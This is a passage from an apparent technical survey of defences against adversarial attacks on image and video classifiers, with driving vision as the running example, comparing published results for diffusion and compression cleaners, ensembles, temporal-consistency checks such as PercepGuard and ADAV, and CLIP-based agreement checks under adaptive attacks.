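At the same budget, DiffPure's robust accuracy is more than 30 points below that of the best adversarially trained model. But DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier, and it isn't specific to one kind of perturbation. The same system kept 78% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5.

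How well a diffusion cleaner works depends on the images it was trained on. When Du and colleagues used diffusion models to clean CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 8% with a model trained on pictures of food, 35% with one trained on CIFAR-10, and 38% with one trained on a broader collection. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that diffusion cleaners are especially sensitive to changes in colour, which could be a problem for a car's vision system at dusk.

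Using several cleaners may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, optimised attacks against one diffusion cleaner and tested them against eight other cleaners, including blurring, JPEG compression and other diffusion methods. With a budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker always had the target classifier and lacked only the cleaner. A defender who picks a cleaner at random for each image would gain little against this attack.

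### Cleaning by compression

Image compression discards fine detail that people rarely notice, which may include the attacker's changes. JPEG compression takes little computation but gives weak protection. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on web-shop pages viewed by AI agents. Accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against those who did.

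Räber and colleagues tested neural-network compressors placed in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. One, called Hyperprior, seemed an almost perfect defence, with 79% accuracy under a white-box attack at 4/255. When they replaced its gradients with random numbers, the attack did no worse, so the real gradients had been useless to the attacker. When they instead used gradients from a second network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 1%.

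Compressors that fill in realistic detail resisted attacks better. One of these, CRDR, replaces what it discards with plausible textures, which can cover the attacker's changes. It kept 36% accuracy under a ten-step attack, which looks close to the diffusion cleaners' published results. With 400 steps, accuracy fell to 19%, compared with 8% at CRDR's least realistic setting. Realism seems to help, but most attacks still succeed. CRDR also reduced accuracy on clean images from about 81% to 62%.

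Compression is at least fast enough for the car. On one graphics card, CRDR took 1.5 seconds to clean 100 images, or 15 milliseconds each, while Lee and Kim's diffusion method took more than an hour, or over 36 seconds each. The car would travel 500 metres in 36 seconds.

### Putting a cleaner in front of a robust model

Cleaning and adversarial training work in different ways, so a designer might expect their benefits to add up. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation for each input. Four of them, by Wu, Alfarra, Hwang, Mao and their respective colleagues, adjust the image before an already robust classifier processes it. The tests used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

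| Cleaner | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Robust classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hwang | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

None of the four cleaners improved on the classifier behind it, and three made it worse. But in the same study, a cleaner by Yoon and colleagues raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, so cleaning can help when the classifier isn't already robust.

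A fifth defence, which adds a stabilising layer inside a robust model, appeared to improve robustness because of a careless test. Its designers attacked the original model with AutoAttack and tried the resulting images on the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and it failed on most images because the model was robust, so most of the test images were clean. On 1,000 images, the defended model scored 60.9% in this test, compared with 53.9% for the original. When Croce and colleagues used attacks that always return a changed image, the defended model scored 52.2%, lower than the original.

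Training the model together with the cleaner doesn't necessarily solve the problem. ME-Net randomly deletes pixels, fills them in from the rest of the image and trains the classifier on the results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested a version that also used adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 50% in a test like the original one, but 32% when the attack averaged its gradients over many random deletions. The same kind of network had more than 40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used to train the ME-Net version was too weak because it didn't account for the random deletions.

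Räber and colleagues ran the broadest test of the combination. They put CRDR in front of 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, and every model's robust accuracy fell by 3.9 to 6.0 points at 4/255. Clean accuracy also fell, by 1.4 to 2.7 points. They suggest that compression removes details the robust models rely on, or that adversarial training has fitted these models too closely to clean images and PGD noise. They haven't tested either explanation.

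These losses are consistent with the theory of evasion sets, which guarantees that a stack is at least as hard to beat as its strongest check, because the guarantee applies only to checks that can do nothing but refuse an answer. A cleaner changes the image, so the robust model may receive images unlike any it was trained on. The most promising version of the combination is still a diffusion cleaner with a robust model trained on its output, tested with exact gradients, which none of these experiments tried.

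### Networks trained to disagree

Pang and colleagues introduced adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP) in 2019. It trains the networks in an ensemble to disagree about the wrong labels, to try to stop a single change to an image from fooling most of them. For each network, ADP removes the correct label's probability and scales the remaining probabilities into a vector of length 1. Training rewards the ensemble for spreading these vectors apart, as measured by the volume they span.

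With two networks, the squared volume is 1 − cos²(angle between the arrows). If both networks assign all their non-Stop probability to Speed Limit 45, the arrows coincide and the score is 0. If one assigns it all to Speed Limit 45 and the other assigns it all to Yield, the score is 1, even when both give Stop a probability close to 1.

ADP's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because, at a larger budget, it had apparently beaten adversarial training. They also noticed that the original test used only ten attack steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250, and to 7% with three attempts per image. They then used a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the model misclassifies and moves back towards the original. This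 reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

The original attacks on ADP stopped too early; the defence had no hidden gradients or randomness to overcome. ADP's measure of diversity is also incomplete, since two networks can differ in which wrong label they score highest on a clean image and still both misclassify the same altered version.

Later methods measure diversity by whether networks share weaknesses to attack. DVERGE (Huanrui Yang and colleagues, 2020) makes images that look like a stop sign but produce the inner activations of a different sign, such as a speed-limit sign, in one network. It then trains the other networks to label these images Stop, so that they don't share the first network's weakness. TRS (Zhuolin Yang and colleagues, 2021) compares the networks' gradients. If two networks' gradients point the same way, a change that raises one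 network's loss will probably raise the other's too. TRS penalises this similarity. It also penalises loss surfaces that bend sharply, because gradients that differ at the clean image may point the same way a short distance from it.

Both methods resist transferred attacks better than ADP, according to their designers. This helps against an attacker who has to work on a substitute model, but Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 experiments showed that it gives much less protection against one who has access to the whole ensemble.

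Adversarial training can also reduce the diversity of a set of models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between a robust and an ordinary model with the same architecture, but can transfer better between robust models with different architectures. A likely reason is that robust models learn to rely on similar features. A robust convolutional network and a robust transformer may therefore be less independent than their different architectures suggest.

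### How a robust classifier helps the other layers

The attacker chooses which images reach an explanation or uncertainty check. If the classifier has no robustness, the attacker can get almost any image misclassified within the perturbation budget, so the system's security depends on the check catching nearly every attack. With the best ImageNet model, the known attacks at 4/255 fail on 62% of images, so those images don't produce a wrong label even if the attacker evades every check.

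A robust classifier can also make the checks harder to evade. Every evasion set contains only images that the classifier misclassifies, so a classifier that makes fewer mistakes shrinks all the sets. An attacker who needs most of the perturbation budget to change the label has less left for lowering an alarm score or making a saliency map look normal.

Robust training and certificates help only against the kinds of change they cover. A model trained against faint changes may still misread a sign with stickers on it. Even when the classifier's label is robust, an attacker can still set off the checks, which may then refuse an image that the classifier would have read correctly.

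## Tests of consistency across video frames

In tests, checks that compare video frames have worked best when an object's motion is inconsistent with the wrong label the model gives it. They provide much less protection against a sticker that stays on a sign.

### Predicting a frame from earlier ones

Optical flow is an estimate of how far, and in which direction, each part of an image has moved between two frames. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses it to detect attacked frames. The system estimates the flow between an earlier frame and the current one, then shifts the earlier frame's pixels to predict the current frame. It runs the vision model on both the real and predicted frames. On clean video, the two outputs should nearly match. If an attacker has altered only the current frame, the predicted frame is made of clean pixels, so the outputs differ and the system raises an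 alarm.

AdvIT detected more than 95% of attacked frames across four tasks, including object detection and labelling every pixel. It was less reliable against stronger attacks on object detectors. When it compared each frame with one earlier frame, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.84 as the largest allowed pixel change rose from 2 to 32 levels on the usual 256-level colour scale. With five earlier frames, it fell only from 0.999 to 0.95. Each check took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds, so the slowest would last for 12 frames of a car's video at 30 frames per second.

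Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, looking for a change that would fool the model on both the real frame and the predicted ones. AdvIT adds random noise to the flow, so the attack averaged over 30 draws of that noise. The detection rate barely changed. However, in their formula the attacker can alter only the current frame. The predicted frame takes its pixels from earlier, clean frames, so the attacker can influence it only by distorting the flow estimate. A sticker on a stop sign also appears in the earlier frames, and the flow carries it into the prediction with the rest of the sign.

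AdvIT's score for object detectors measures how well the boxes in the two frames overlap and ignores their labels. If stickers on a stop sign make the detector label it Speed Limit 45 but leave the box where it was, the score doesn't change.

*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) pointed out that *AdvIT* offered no way to recover the right answer. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) tries to recover it by searching for a small counter-change to the video that makes the optical flow consistent again. On two collections of action videos, this method raised accuracy by up to 72 points under ordinary attacks, but by only a little over 7 points when the attacker knew about it.

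### Comparing an object's label with its movement

PercepGuard uses only the output of the detector and tracker, not the pixels. Man, Muller and colleagues designed it in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023) for attacks that change an object's label, such as making a detector label a car as a person so that the vehicle behind brakes on a motorway. The tracker gives each object a box in every frame, described by the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. People tend to have tall, narrow boxes that drift towards the edge of the picture as the camera passes them, while a car ahead has a wider box that stays near the centre.

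PercepGuard uses a small recurrent network to predict an object's class from the movement of its bounding boxes, without using the object's appearance. The network processes the boxes in order and updates an internal summary after each one. If its prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

Man and colleagues trained one version on about 5,000 bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks from BDD100K, a collection of real American driving videos. It wrongly flagged 5% of unattacked objects. Its accuracy levelled off after four or five frames, which they calculated would take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos had five frames a second, so five frames took about a second, during which the car would travel 14 metres. A network trained on those videos might need retraining to handle the much smaller movements between frames at 30 frames a second.

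A second version used Carla, a driving simulator, because the real videos lacked data on the vehicle's own velocity and the object's velocity relative to it. A box that stays in the middle of the picture could be a person if the car is stationary, but not if the car is doing 40 miles an hour. This version had three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs) and wrongly flagged about 8% of unattacked objects, whether or not it used the velocities.

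### What the adaptive attacker could do

The simulated attacker knew every parameter of the detector and of PercepGuard, had the raw camera frames, and tried to get a car labelled as a person. For each video, the attack ran up to 1,000 optimisation steps on an objective that combined the detector's label with PercepGuard's prediction. The patch could show a different pattern in every frame, which requires a screen or a projector. The largest patch was 60 pixels wide in an image 416 pixels wide, enough to cover the back of most cars in the real videos.

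| Data | What the attacker controlled | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, boxes only | Patch 20 pixels wide | 98.7% | 5% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Patch 40 pixels wide | 90.3% | 5% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Patch 60 pixels wide | 85.7% | 5% |
| Carla, boxes and velocities | Patch 60 pixels wide | 99.4% | 8% |
| Carla, boxes and velocities | The same patch and the LiDAR (laser) sensor | 97.9% | 8% |
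| Carla, boxes and velocities | The same patch and the speed sensor | 85.3% | 8% |
| Carla, boxes and velocities | The same patch and both sensors | 72.7% | 8% |

The 99% detection rate against adaptive attacks and the 5% false-alarm rate in the paper's abstract come from different versions of the system. The version that detected 99% had a false-alarm rate of about 8%, and the version with 5% false alarms detected 86% of the attacks with the largest patch.

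Man and colleagues credit the velocities with raising detection from 86% to 99%, but the two results also differ in dataset and number of classes. The attacks on the sensors are better evidence because they all use the same data. When the attacker also falsified the vehicle's own speed, detection fell by 14 points. Falsifying the LiDAR's relative velocity lowered detection by less than two points, perhaps because the network can infer that velocity from how fast a box grows or shrinks.

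Trying to evade PercepGuard also made it a little harder to fool the detector. With the smallest patch, the attack changed the detector's label for 83% of objects when it ignored PercepGuard and 73% when it tried to evade it. With the largest patch, the figures were 93% and 88%. To evade PercepGuard, the patch has to change the label and also reshape or move the box. These aims partly conflict, but a larger patch gives the attacker enough room to achieve both. In another simulation, a powerful projector could alter more than half of the picture, everything except the sky. PercepGuard's detection rate then fell to 42% on BDD100K but stayed at 97% on Carla with the velocities.

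The physical trials used a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck and a projector in the vehicle behind, in a parking garage and on a campus street at night. PercepGuard, with the speed data, caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two ordinary pictures of people, shown on the screen while the vehicles moved at 2 miles an hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian. It caught every adaptive patch in the trials, but these were the smallest size, which even the version without speed data had nearly always caught in simulation. Man and colleagues estimate that the largest size would need a 120-inch outdoor screen costing perhaps $40,000.

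PercepGuard would not help with the altered stop sign. Stop signs and speed-limit signs both stand still at the roadside, and their bounding boxes grow in the same way as the car approaches. The simulator version also puts all traffic signs in one class, so it cannot tell the two apart. PercepGuard could catch a picture of a stop sign on the back of a moving truck, as it did in the trials.

### Using motion to correct the label

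Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception*, go further and replace suspicious labels. Their system predicts each object's class twice, once mainly from its appearance and once from its motion. The motion data are nine numbers per frame for the object's position, size, velocity and acceleration. The system processes smooth trends separately from rapid jitter, because an adversarial patch often makes the detector's bounding boxes shake.

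If a and m are the probabilities that appearance and motion give to each class k, the disagreement between them is

E = Σ (mₖ − aₖ) × ln(mₖ/aₖ)

When E exceeds 0.2, the system raises an alarm and uses the label from motion. Suppose an object must be a car or a person. If appearance gives "person" 60% and motion gives it 40%, E is 0.16 and the system keeps the label from appearance. If the figures are 90% and 10%, E is 3.5 and the system switches to the label from motion.

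The system was also tested on nuScenes, another collection of driving videos, against large patches made with the method that Eykholt and colleagues had used for their stickers. It detected 93.5% of misclassified objects and corrected the labels of 92.1%, with a false alarm rate of 4.1%. It added 19 milliseconds per frame, so it could run on every frame if the detector took less than 14 milliseconds. The next best system, which Yu, Li and colleagues present in *PhySense*, combines motion with several other cues and corrected 86.5%.

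In the same comparison, PercepGuard had a false-alarm rate of 23.6%, far above the 5% reported in its own paper. A change of data may explain much of the difference. When Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard on the simulator and tested it on real videos, false alarms rose to 17%. Learned patterns of how cars and people move may depend on the camera, the roads and the frame rate, so a designer would need to measure false alarms again for each new vehicle.

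Liu, Nie and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew the parameters of the detector and the defence but could not control the tracker. One smoothed the object's apparent path, one suppressed the jitter, and one lowered E directly while changing the detector's label. The last was the most effective and reduced the share of corrected labels from 92.1% to 72.4%. The false-alarm rate in this test was 12.5%, three times the earlier figure. An attack on some objects should not change the system's output on clean ones, so the clean data or the settings may have differed between the two tests.

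Replacing labels also gives an attacker a new target. If the attacker can make a correctly labelled car appear to move like a person, the system may replace the right label with the wrong one.

### Counting alarms over several frames

At 30 frames a second, a check with a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame would raise 1.5 false alarms a second. The designer could require three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If the check's errors were independent from frame to frame, the chance of three in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the rule would produce a false alarm about once every 4.4 minutes. It would delay a real alarm by only a tenth of a second, or 1.4 metres of travel.

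In practice, false alarms tend to occur in neighbouring frames. Suppose a frame has an 80% chance of a false alarm when the previous frame had one. The chance of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%, and the car meets the condition almost once a second. The average rate per frame is 5% in both cases, so a designer has to measure how long runs of false alarms last on real video.

PercepGuard's 5% false alarm rate is per tracked object rather than per frame. On a street with 20 tracked objects, it would wrongly flag one on average. It also repeats its comparison with every new frame and raises an alarm at any mismatch, so an object that stays in view longer has more chances to cause a false alarm.

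Combining frames by the proportion flagged can work better than requiring an unbroken run. Man and colleagues compared the proportion with the length of the longest run as ways to turn the frame-by-frame alarms of two older detectors into one decision per object. The proportion worked better for both detectors. One likely reason is that a single missed frame breaks a run but barely changes the proportion.

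The car could also take a majority vote on the label itself. If an attack fools each frame independently 20% of the time, a vote over five frames reduces the error rate to 6%. But if the attack succeeds 84.8% of the time, as Eykholt and colleagues recorded from a moving car, the same vote raises the error rate to 97%, again assuming independent frames.

Checking for changes in the label might work better against the strong attack, since about 13 of the car's 86 readings of the sign would still be correct, but this depends on when those readings occur. If they are scattered, the label flips back and forth many times, which is suspicious. If they all come first, while the sign is small and far away, the label changes only once, as it often does on an ordinary drive when the car gets close enough to the sign to classify it correctly.

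### Attacks that stay consistent

Comparing a frame with earlier ones relies on the earlier frames being clean. If the sticker is on the sign before the car arrives, there may be no clean frame. Man and colleagues call this a weakness of AdvIT, because a patch designed to work in many scenes can keep the optical flow consistent over several frames. PercepGuard doesn't need clean earlier frames, since it compares the object's movement with movements learned in training.

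An attacker can also optimise for consistency. Koren (2022), in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, added a consistency term to attacks on models that estimate optical flow. The resulting attacks transferred better to models the attacker couldn't inspect, were harder to detect, and were more effective against a system that estimates time to collision. Consistency therefore doesn't always put the attacker at a disadvantage, although it did in the PercepGuard tests. The difference may be that Koren's attacks only had to be consistent with themselves, while an attacker facing PercepGuard had to match the movement of a different kind of object.

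Slow changes can also escape detection. Suppose the detector's score for Stop falls by one percentage point per frame, from 95% to 45% in 50 frames, or 1.7 seconds. A check that compares each frame with the one five frames earlier measures a difference of five points, which could pass for ordinary variation. Comparing frames that are further apart would reveal the drift, but the car's distance and angle also change more over that time, so the differences in clean video grow too.

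Checks on motion also depend on the tracker, which matches each object's boxes from one frame to the next. An attacker who shifts the boxes can make the tracker attach an object's history to the wrong thing. *VOGUES* checks for such attacks by reconstructing the components of each object separately and using a recurrent network to test whether they behave consistently over time. It detected 96.78% of attacks with 3.29% false alarms, and adaptive attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than in earlier work on trackers. If a patch hides an object completely, however, PercepGuard has no box to examine. Man and colleagues suggest using another sensor for such cases.

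Real scenes also change suddenly, as when a bus moves aside and reveals a sign, or an electronic speed limit switches from 60 to 40. In the tests by Liu, Nie and colleagues, sharp braking raised the disagreement score to its threshold only briefly, while a patch kept it high for many frames. Bicycles and pedestrians were harder to judge than buses and trucks because they move less steadily. Waiting to see whether a disagreement lasts would remove some false alarms, but a car that waits too long will react late to a child running into the road.

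For these reasons, Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard warn the planning software rather than tell it to ignore the object. Failing to detect a misreading also matters because some commercial cars remember signs, so the error may persist after the sign is out of view.

### Time as a defence in video classifiers

A video classifier gives one label to a whole clip, such as "playing the violin". It might resist attacks better than an image classifier because it combines many frames. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VCR-Bench* on 100 clips of human actions. Their main white-box attacks took 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and could alter every frame. They used adaptive attacks on a defence whenever they could compute or approximate its gradient.

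The table gives average accuracy under three of the attacks. Two defences work across frames. One replaces each pixel with its median value over neighbouring frames, and the other shuffles the order of the frames. The last two treat the frames as separate pictures and change their geometry.

| Defence | Repeated gradient steps | Gradient steps with momentum | Attack by Korhonen |
|---|---|---|---|
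| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| Shuffling frames | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% |

In the full results, the median lowered accuracy under all seven attacks. A median removes changes that appear in a minority of frames, but these attackers could alter every frame. It also blurs anything that moves. Under one of the weakest attacks, accuracy was 67% without a defence and 62% with the median, so the blurring probably lowers accuracy by itself. Shuffling helped against Korhonen's attack but did almost nothing against the two gradient attacks. Even rotation, the best defence here, left most of those attacks successful.

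How the classifier itself combines frames may matter more. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 10.8% to 40.4% across 19 models, and the most accurate model on clean clips fell from 86.7% to 27.0%. TAdaFormer, which adapts its processing to how the clip changes over time, did best under attack. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that the way a model combines evidence across frames matters more than whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. This is a reasonable guess, but the models differ in many other ways, including their training data. The attacks on TAdaFormer used an average of nearly 19 of the 20 steps allowed, so longer attacks might lower its score.

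These results show that smoothing a video over time is a poor defence when the attacker can change the whole video. They are not evidence against AdvIT or PercepGuard, which raise an alarm when frames disagree.

### Video language models

Video language models answer questions about a video in words, and platforms can use them to look for violence or other banned content. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences on five such models. Some attacks hid a harmful clip in a longer video so that the model's frame sampler would skip it. Others overlaid the clip on every frame, where a person could easily see it but the model failed to report it. None of the attacks added small perturbations.

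The tests combined the defences and models with five attacks and three kinds of content, giving 825 combinations with 100 videos each. Every video had already fooled the undefended model, so the score is the share of failures that a defence reversed. Most scores were zero or in single digits. The choice of model explained 25% of the variation in the scores, and the choice of defence only 3%.

Ten of the eleven defences treat each frame as a separate image. The other, VideoPure, is a diffusion cleaner that processes the whole clip and uses optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent. It reversed 3.4% of failures, compared with an average of 4.2% for the other ten.

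Zhu and colleagues blame the frame sampling. The models in their tests receive 32 frames regardless of the video's length. In a five-minute video, that is about one frame every ten seconds, and the optical flow between frames that far apart doesn't correspond to any real movement. The same problem would affect AdvIT or any other check that relies on continuous motion, so a designer should run such checks on the full video before sampling.

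That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out a simpler one. If the sampler has skipped the harmful clip, no cleaner can restore it, and if the clip is plainly visible in every frame, there is no adversarial noise to remove. Testing VideoPure on consecutive frames with small perturbations would show how well it works under the conditions it was designed for.

An attacker can also exploit the way a model links frames over time. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attacked models that describe driving scenes. Against one model, altering important objects in selected frames succeeded 32.6% of the time, and also disrupting the links between consecutive frames raised this to 71%. An attack counted as successful if the model's description shared few words with its original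 one, which is a looser test than a wrong label. The attack makes neighbouring frames less alike to the model, so a consistency check might well detect it, but the researchers did not test one.

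## Combined systems measured by their own designers

Designers who test their own combined defences usually report a large gain over an undefended model. The gain shrinks when they attack the complete system, and few of their tests show which component produced it.

### A temporal check followed by an explanation check

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) describes ADAV, a defence against patches that make a detector miss most or all of the objects in a scene. It has two stages, and the second runs only if the first raises an alarm.

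ADAV's first stage compares the detector's current output with its output half a second earlier. The detector, YOLOv5s, produces 25,200 candidate boxes for each frame before it discards the weak ones, and ADAV computes the mean squared difference between the full sets of values for the two frames. This difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) for two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) for a clean frame and a patched one.

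ADAV's second stage computes a saliency map for the difference between the two outputs rather than for a label. It takes the gradient of this difference, so the map shows which pixels did most to make the outputs inconsistent. It adds up the gradients in windows of 20 × 20 pixels and finds the windows with totals far above the median for that image. It paints those windows a neutral colour and runs the detector again.

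Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos from BDD100K and on copies with a moving patch pasted in. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the right objects and reports fewer false ones.

| Defence | mAP under attack | mAP on clean video | Frames per second, attacked / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 / 63 |
| JPEG compression | 0.23 | 0.41 | 8 / 8 |
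| Smoothing areas of sharp detail | 0.30 | 0.38 | 35 / 35 |
| Adding a border trained to counter patches | 0.20 | 0.43 | 62 / 63 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 / 56 |

ADAV recovered a little over half of the quality lost to the patch and did less damage on clean video than the other defences. Its first stage detected 95% of frames in which the patch was about its full training size or larger, but only 52% of frames with smaller patches. Mu considers the smaller patches less important because they do less harm.

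The published accuracy, precision and recall imply an unreported false-alarm rate of about 19% of clean frames, or nearly six a second for the car. Mu argues that false alarms matter little because the second stage may find nothing to mask, and the small drop in clean mAP supports this. But if a fifth of clean frames went through the slow second stage, ADAV should manage at most about 45 frames a second on clean video, not the reported 56. The frames in the speed test may have caused fewer false alarms.

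ADAV assumes that the first half-second of video contains no patch, and then stores every output that passes the first stage as a clean reference. A patch on a real sign looks tiny at first because it is far away. If it passes while small, the patched output becomes the reference for later frames, and the difference may never become large enough to raise an alarm. The test covers part of this problem because the patches grew and shrank, but each one appeared suddenly in the middle of a video, which favours a check for sudden change.

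Mu trained the patch against the detector alone and did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker who wanted to hide only the car ahead would need to change far fewer of the 25,200 candidates than one who wanted to hide everything, and could also add the difference score to the attack's objective. Mu also reports no ablation, such as running the masking stage on every frame, which would show whether the temporal check improves detection or only saves time.

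### A robust classifier that must agree with CLIP

Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, built Multi-Shield, which pairs an image classifier with CLIP. CLIP compares the image with a phrase for each possible label, such as "Picture of a parrot", and picks the label whose phrase is closest. Multi-Shield outputs a label if CLIP and the classifier agree on it, and abstains otherwise. This is stricter than the vote in ATHENA, where a label can win even if some members reject it.

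The tests used AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. All figures in the table are percentages. Refusing an image counts as an error if the image is clean and as a success if it was attacked. The rows for robust models are averages over five classifiers for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The other classifiers had no adversarial training.

| Classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, with CLIP | Attacked, alone | With CLIP, attack on classifier only | With CLIP, attack on both |
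|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 88.8 | 87.0 | 59.4 | 91.6 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet, robust | 73.9 | 66.2 | 21.6 | 88.5 | 27.3 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 90.5 | 0.3 | 97.1 | 71.3 |
| Caltech-101, transformer | 96.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 39.2 |
| Food-101, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 74.4 |
| Food-101, transformer | 86.2 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 27.9 |
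| Oxford-IIIT Pets, ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 1.1 | 94.8 | 28.4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets, transformer | 91.3 | 88.2 | 0.5 | 97.8 | 18.4 |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 0.3 | 98.8 | 61.2 |
| STL-10, transformer | 97.8 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 17.2 |

The fifth column is a static test in which the attack did not target CLIP, so CLIP's answer usually stayed the same and the system abstained. When the attack targeted both models, CLIP added 3.3 points to the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and 5.7 points to the robust ImageNet ones. On ImageNet, it also lowered clean accuracy by 7.7 points, more than it gained under attack.

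Few of Multi-Shield's successes under the joint attack came from abstaining, which it did on less than 1% of attacked images on the robust CIFAR-10 models. Most of the gain came from images on which the attacker, who now had to push both models to the same wrong label, could no longer fool even the classifier. The theory of evasion sets predicts this result when the sets overlap only partly, but a weak attack would also produce it.

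The results for ordinary classifiers give some reason to suspect that the attack was weak. On Caltech-101, attacking the ResNet-50 alone cut its accuracy to 0.3%, and Villani and colleagues note that attacking CLIP alone cuts its accuracy to 0%. Yet the pair scored 71.3%, with refusals on only 4.2% of images. It is also possible that the two models share few weaknesses, even though each fails almost completely alone. The transformers did worse than the ResNets on all four datasets, which fits this explanation because CLIP's image encoder is also a transformer and attacks tend to transfer between similar networks. An attack that tried each wrong label in turn as a shared target for both models would help settle the question.

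A score against a static attack can be very misleading. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Deep Neural Rejection, an older detector that looks for unusual activity in a network's inner layers, scored 96.1% under the static attack, ahead of Multi-Shield's 91.9%. Under adaptive attacks, it scored 0% and Multi-Shield scored 20.2%. With the most accurate robust classifier, however, the two scored almost the same under adaptive attacks, at 66.6% and 66.9%.

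Multi-Shield has only two parts, so they are easy to test separately. The published results cover the classifier, CLIP and the pair, each under an attack aimed at it. They don't include a test with a second ordinary classifier in CLIP's place, which would show whether CLIP's link to language helps or whether any different network would work as well.

### Explanations inside an uncertainty model

GuardAI is a European Union project on protecting AI in vehicles, drones and mobile networks. Its researchers have designed a combination of two uncertainty methods, one of which relies on explanations. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) describe both methods in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*.

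The explanation-based method is GUIDE, by the same group as C-EDL. It leaves a trained classifier unchanged and attaches a small model that estimates the classifier's uncertainty. GUIDE uses layer-wise relevance propagation to choose which of the classifier's layers the small model takes as input. This technique works backwards from the classifier's prediction, dividing the credit, or relevance, at each layer among the neurons that contributed. GUIDE then ranks the layers by average relevance and keeps the smallest set whose combined relevance exceeds a chosen share of the total.

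The small model then learns from increasingly noisy images. GUIDE first adds noise mainly to the regions that mattered most to the classifier, and later to the whole image. As the noise increases, the training target moves from the correct label towards equal probability for every label. With ten labels, the halfway target assigns 55% to the correct label and 5% to each of the others. The small model outputs evidence for each label, as in evidential learning, so it learns to output less evidence as the image gets noisier.

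GUIDE uses explanations only during training, so a car running it would not compute a saliency map while driving. An attacker would face one uncertainty score rather than two separate checks.

*Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests of GUIDE on CIFAR-100, house numbers and photographs of weeds. GUIDE's AUROC was above 0.948. It accepted about 87% of familiar images, at most 8% of unfamiliar ones and at most 5% of attacked ones. This is a much better balance than that of C-EDL, which refused 45% of clean images on CIFAR-10, though the datasets differ. On handwritten digits, the attacks were PGD, the one-step method and random black and white pixels. None is described as targeting GUIDE's own score.

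C-EDL is meant to wrap around GUIDE and compare GUIDE's results on several altered copies of each image. Pikoulis and colleagues present this as a design and list integrating the two methods among their next steps, so there were no results for the combination as of January 2026.

Good results for GUIDE and C-EDL separately don't guarantee good results for the combination. GUIDE learns to be less confident when an image is noisy, and C-EDL adds faint noise to the copies it makes of each image. If GUIDE reacts to that noise, clean images will lose evidence too, and the system will reject more of them. Measuring the acceptance rate on clean images with and without C-EDL would show whether this happens.

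### Four cues about each object

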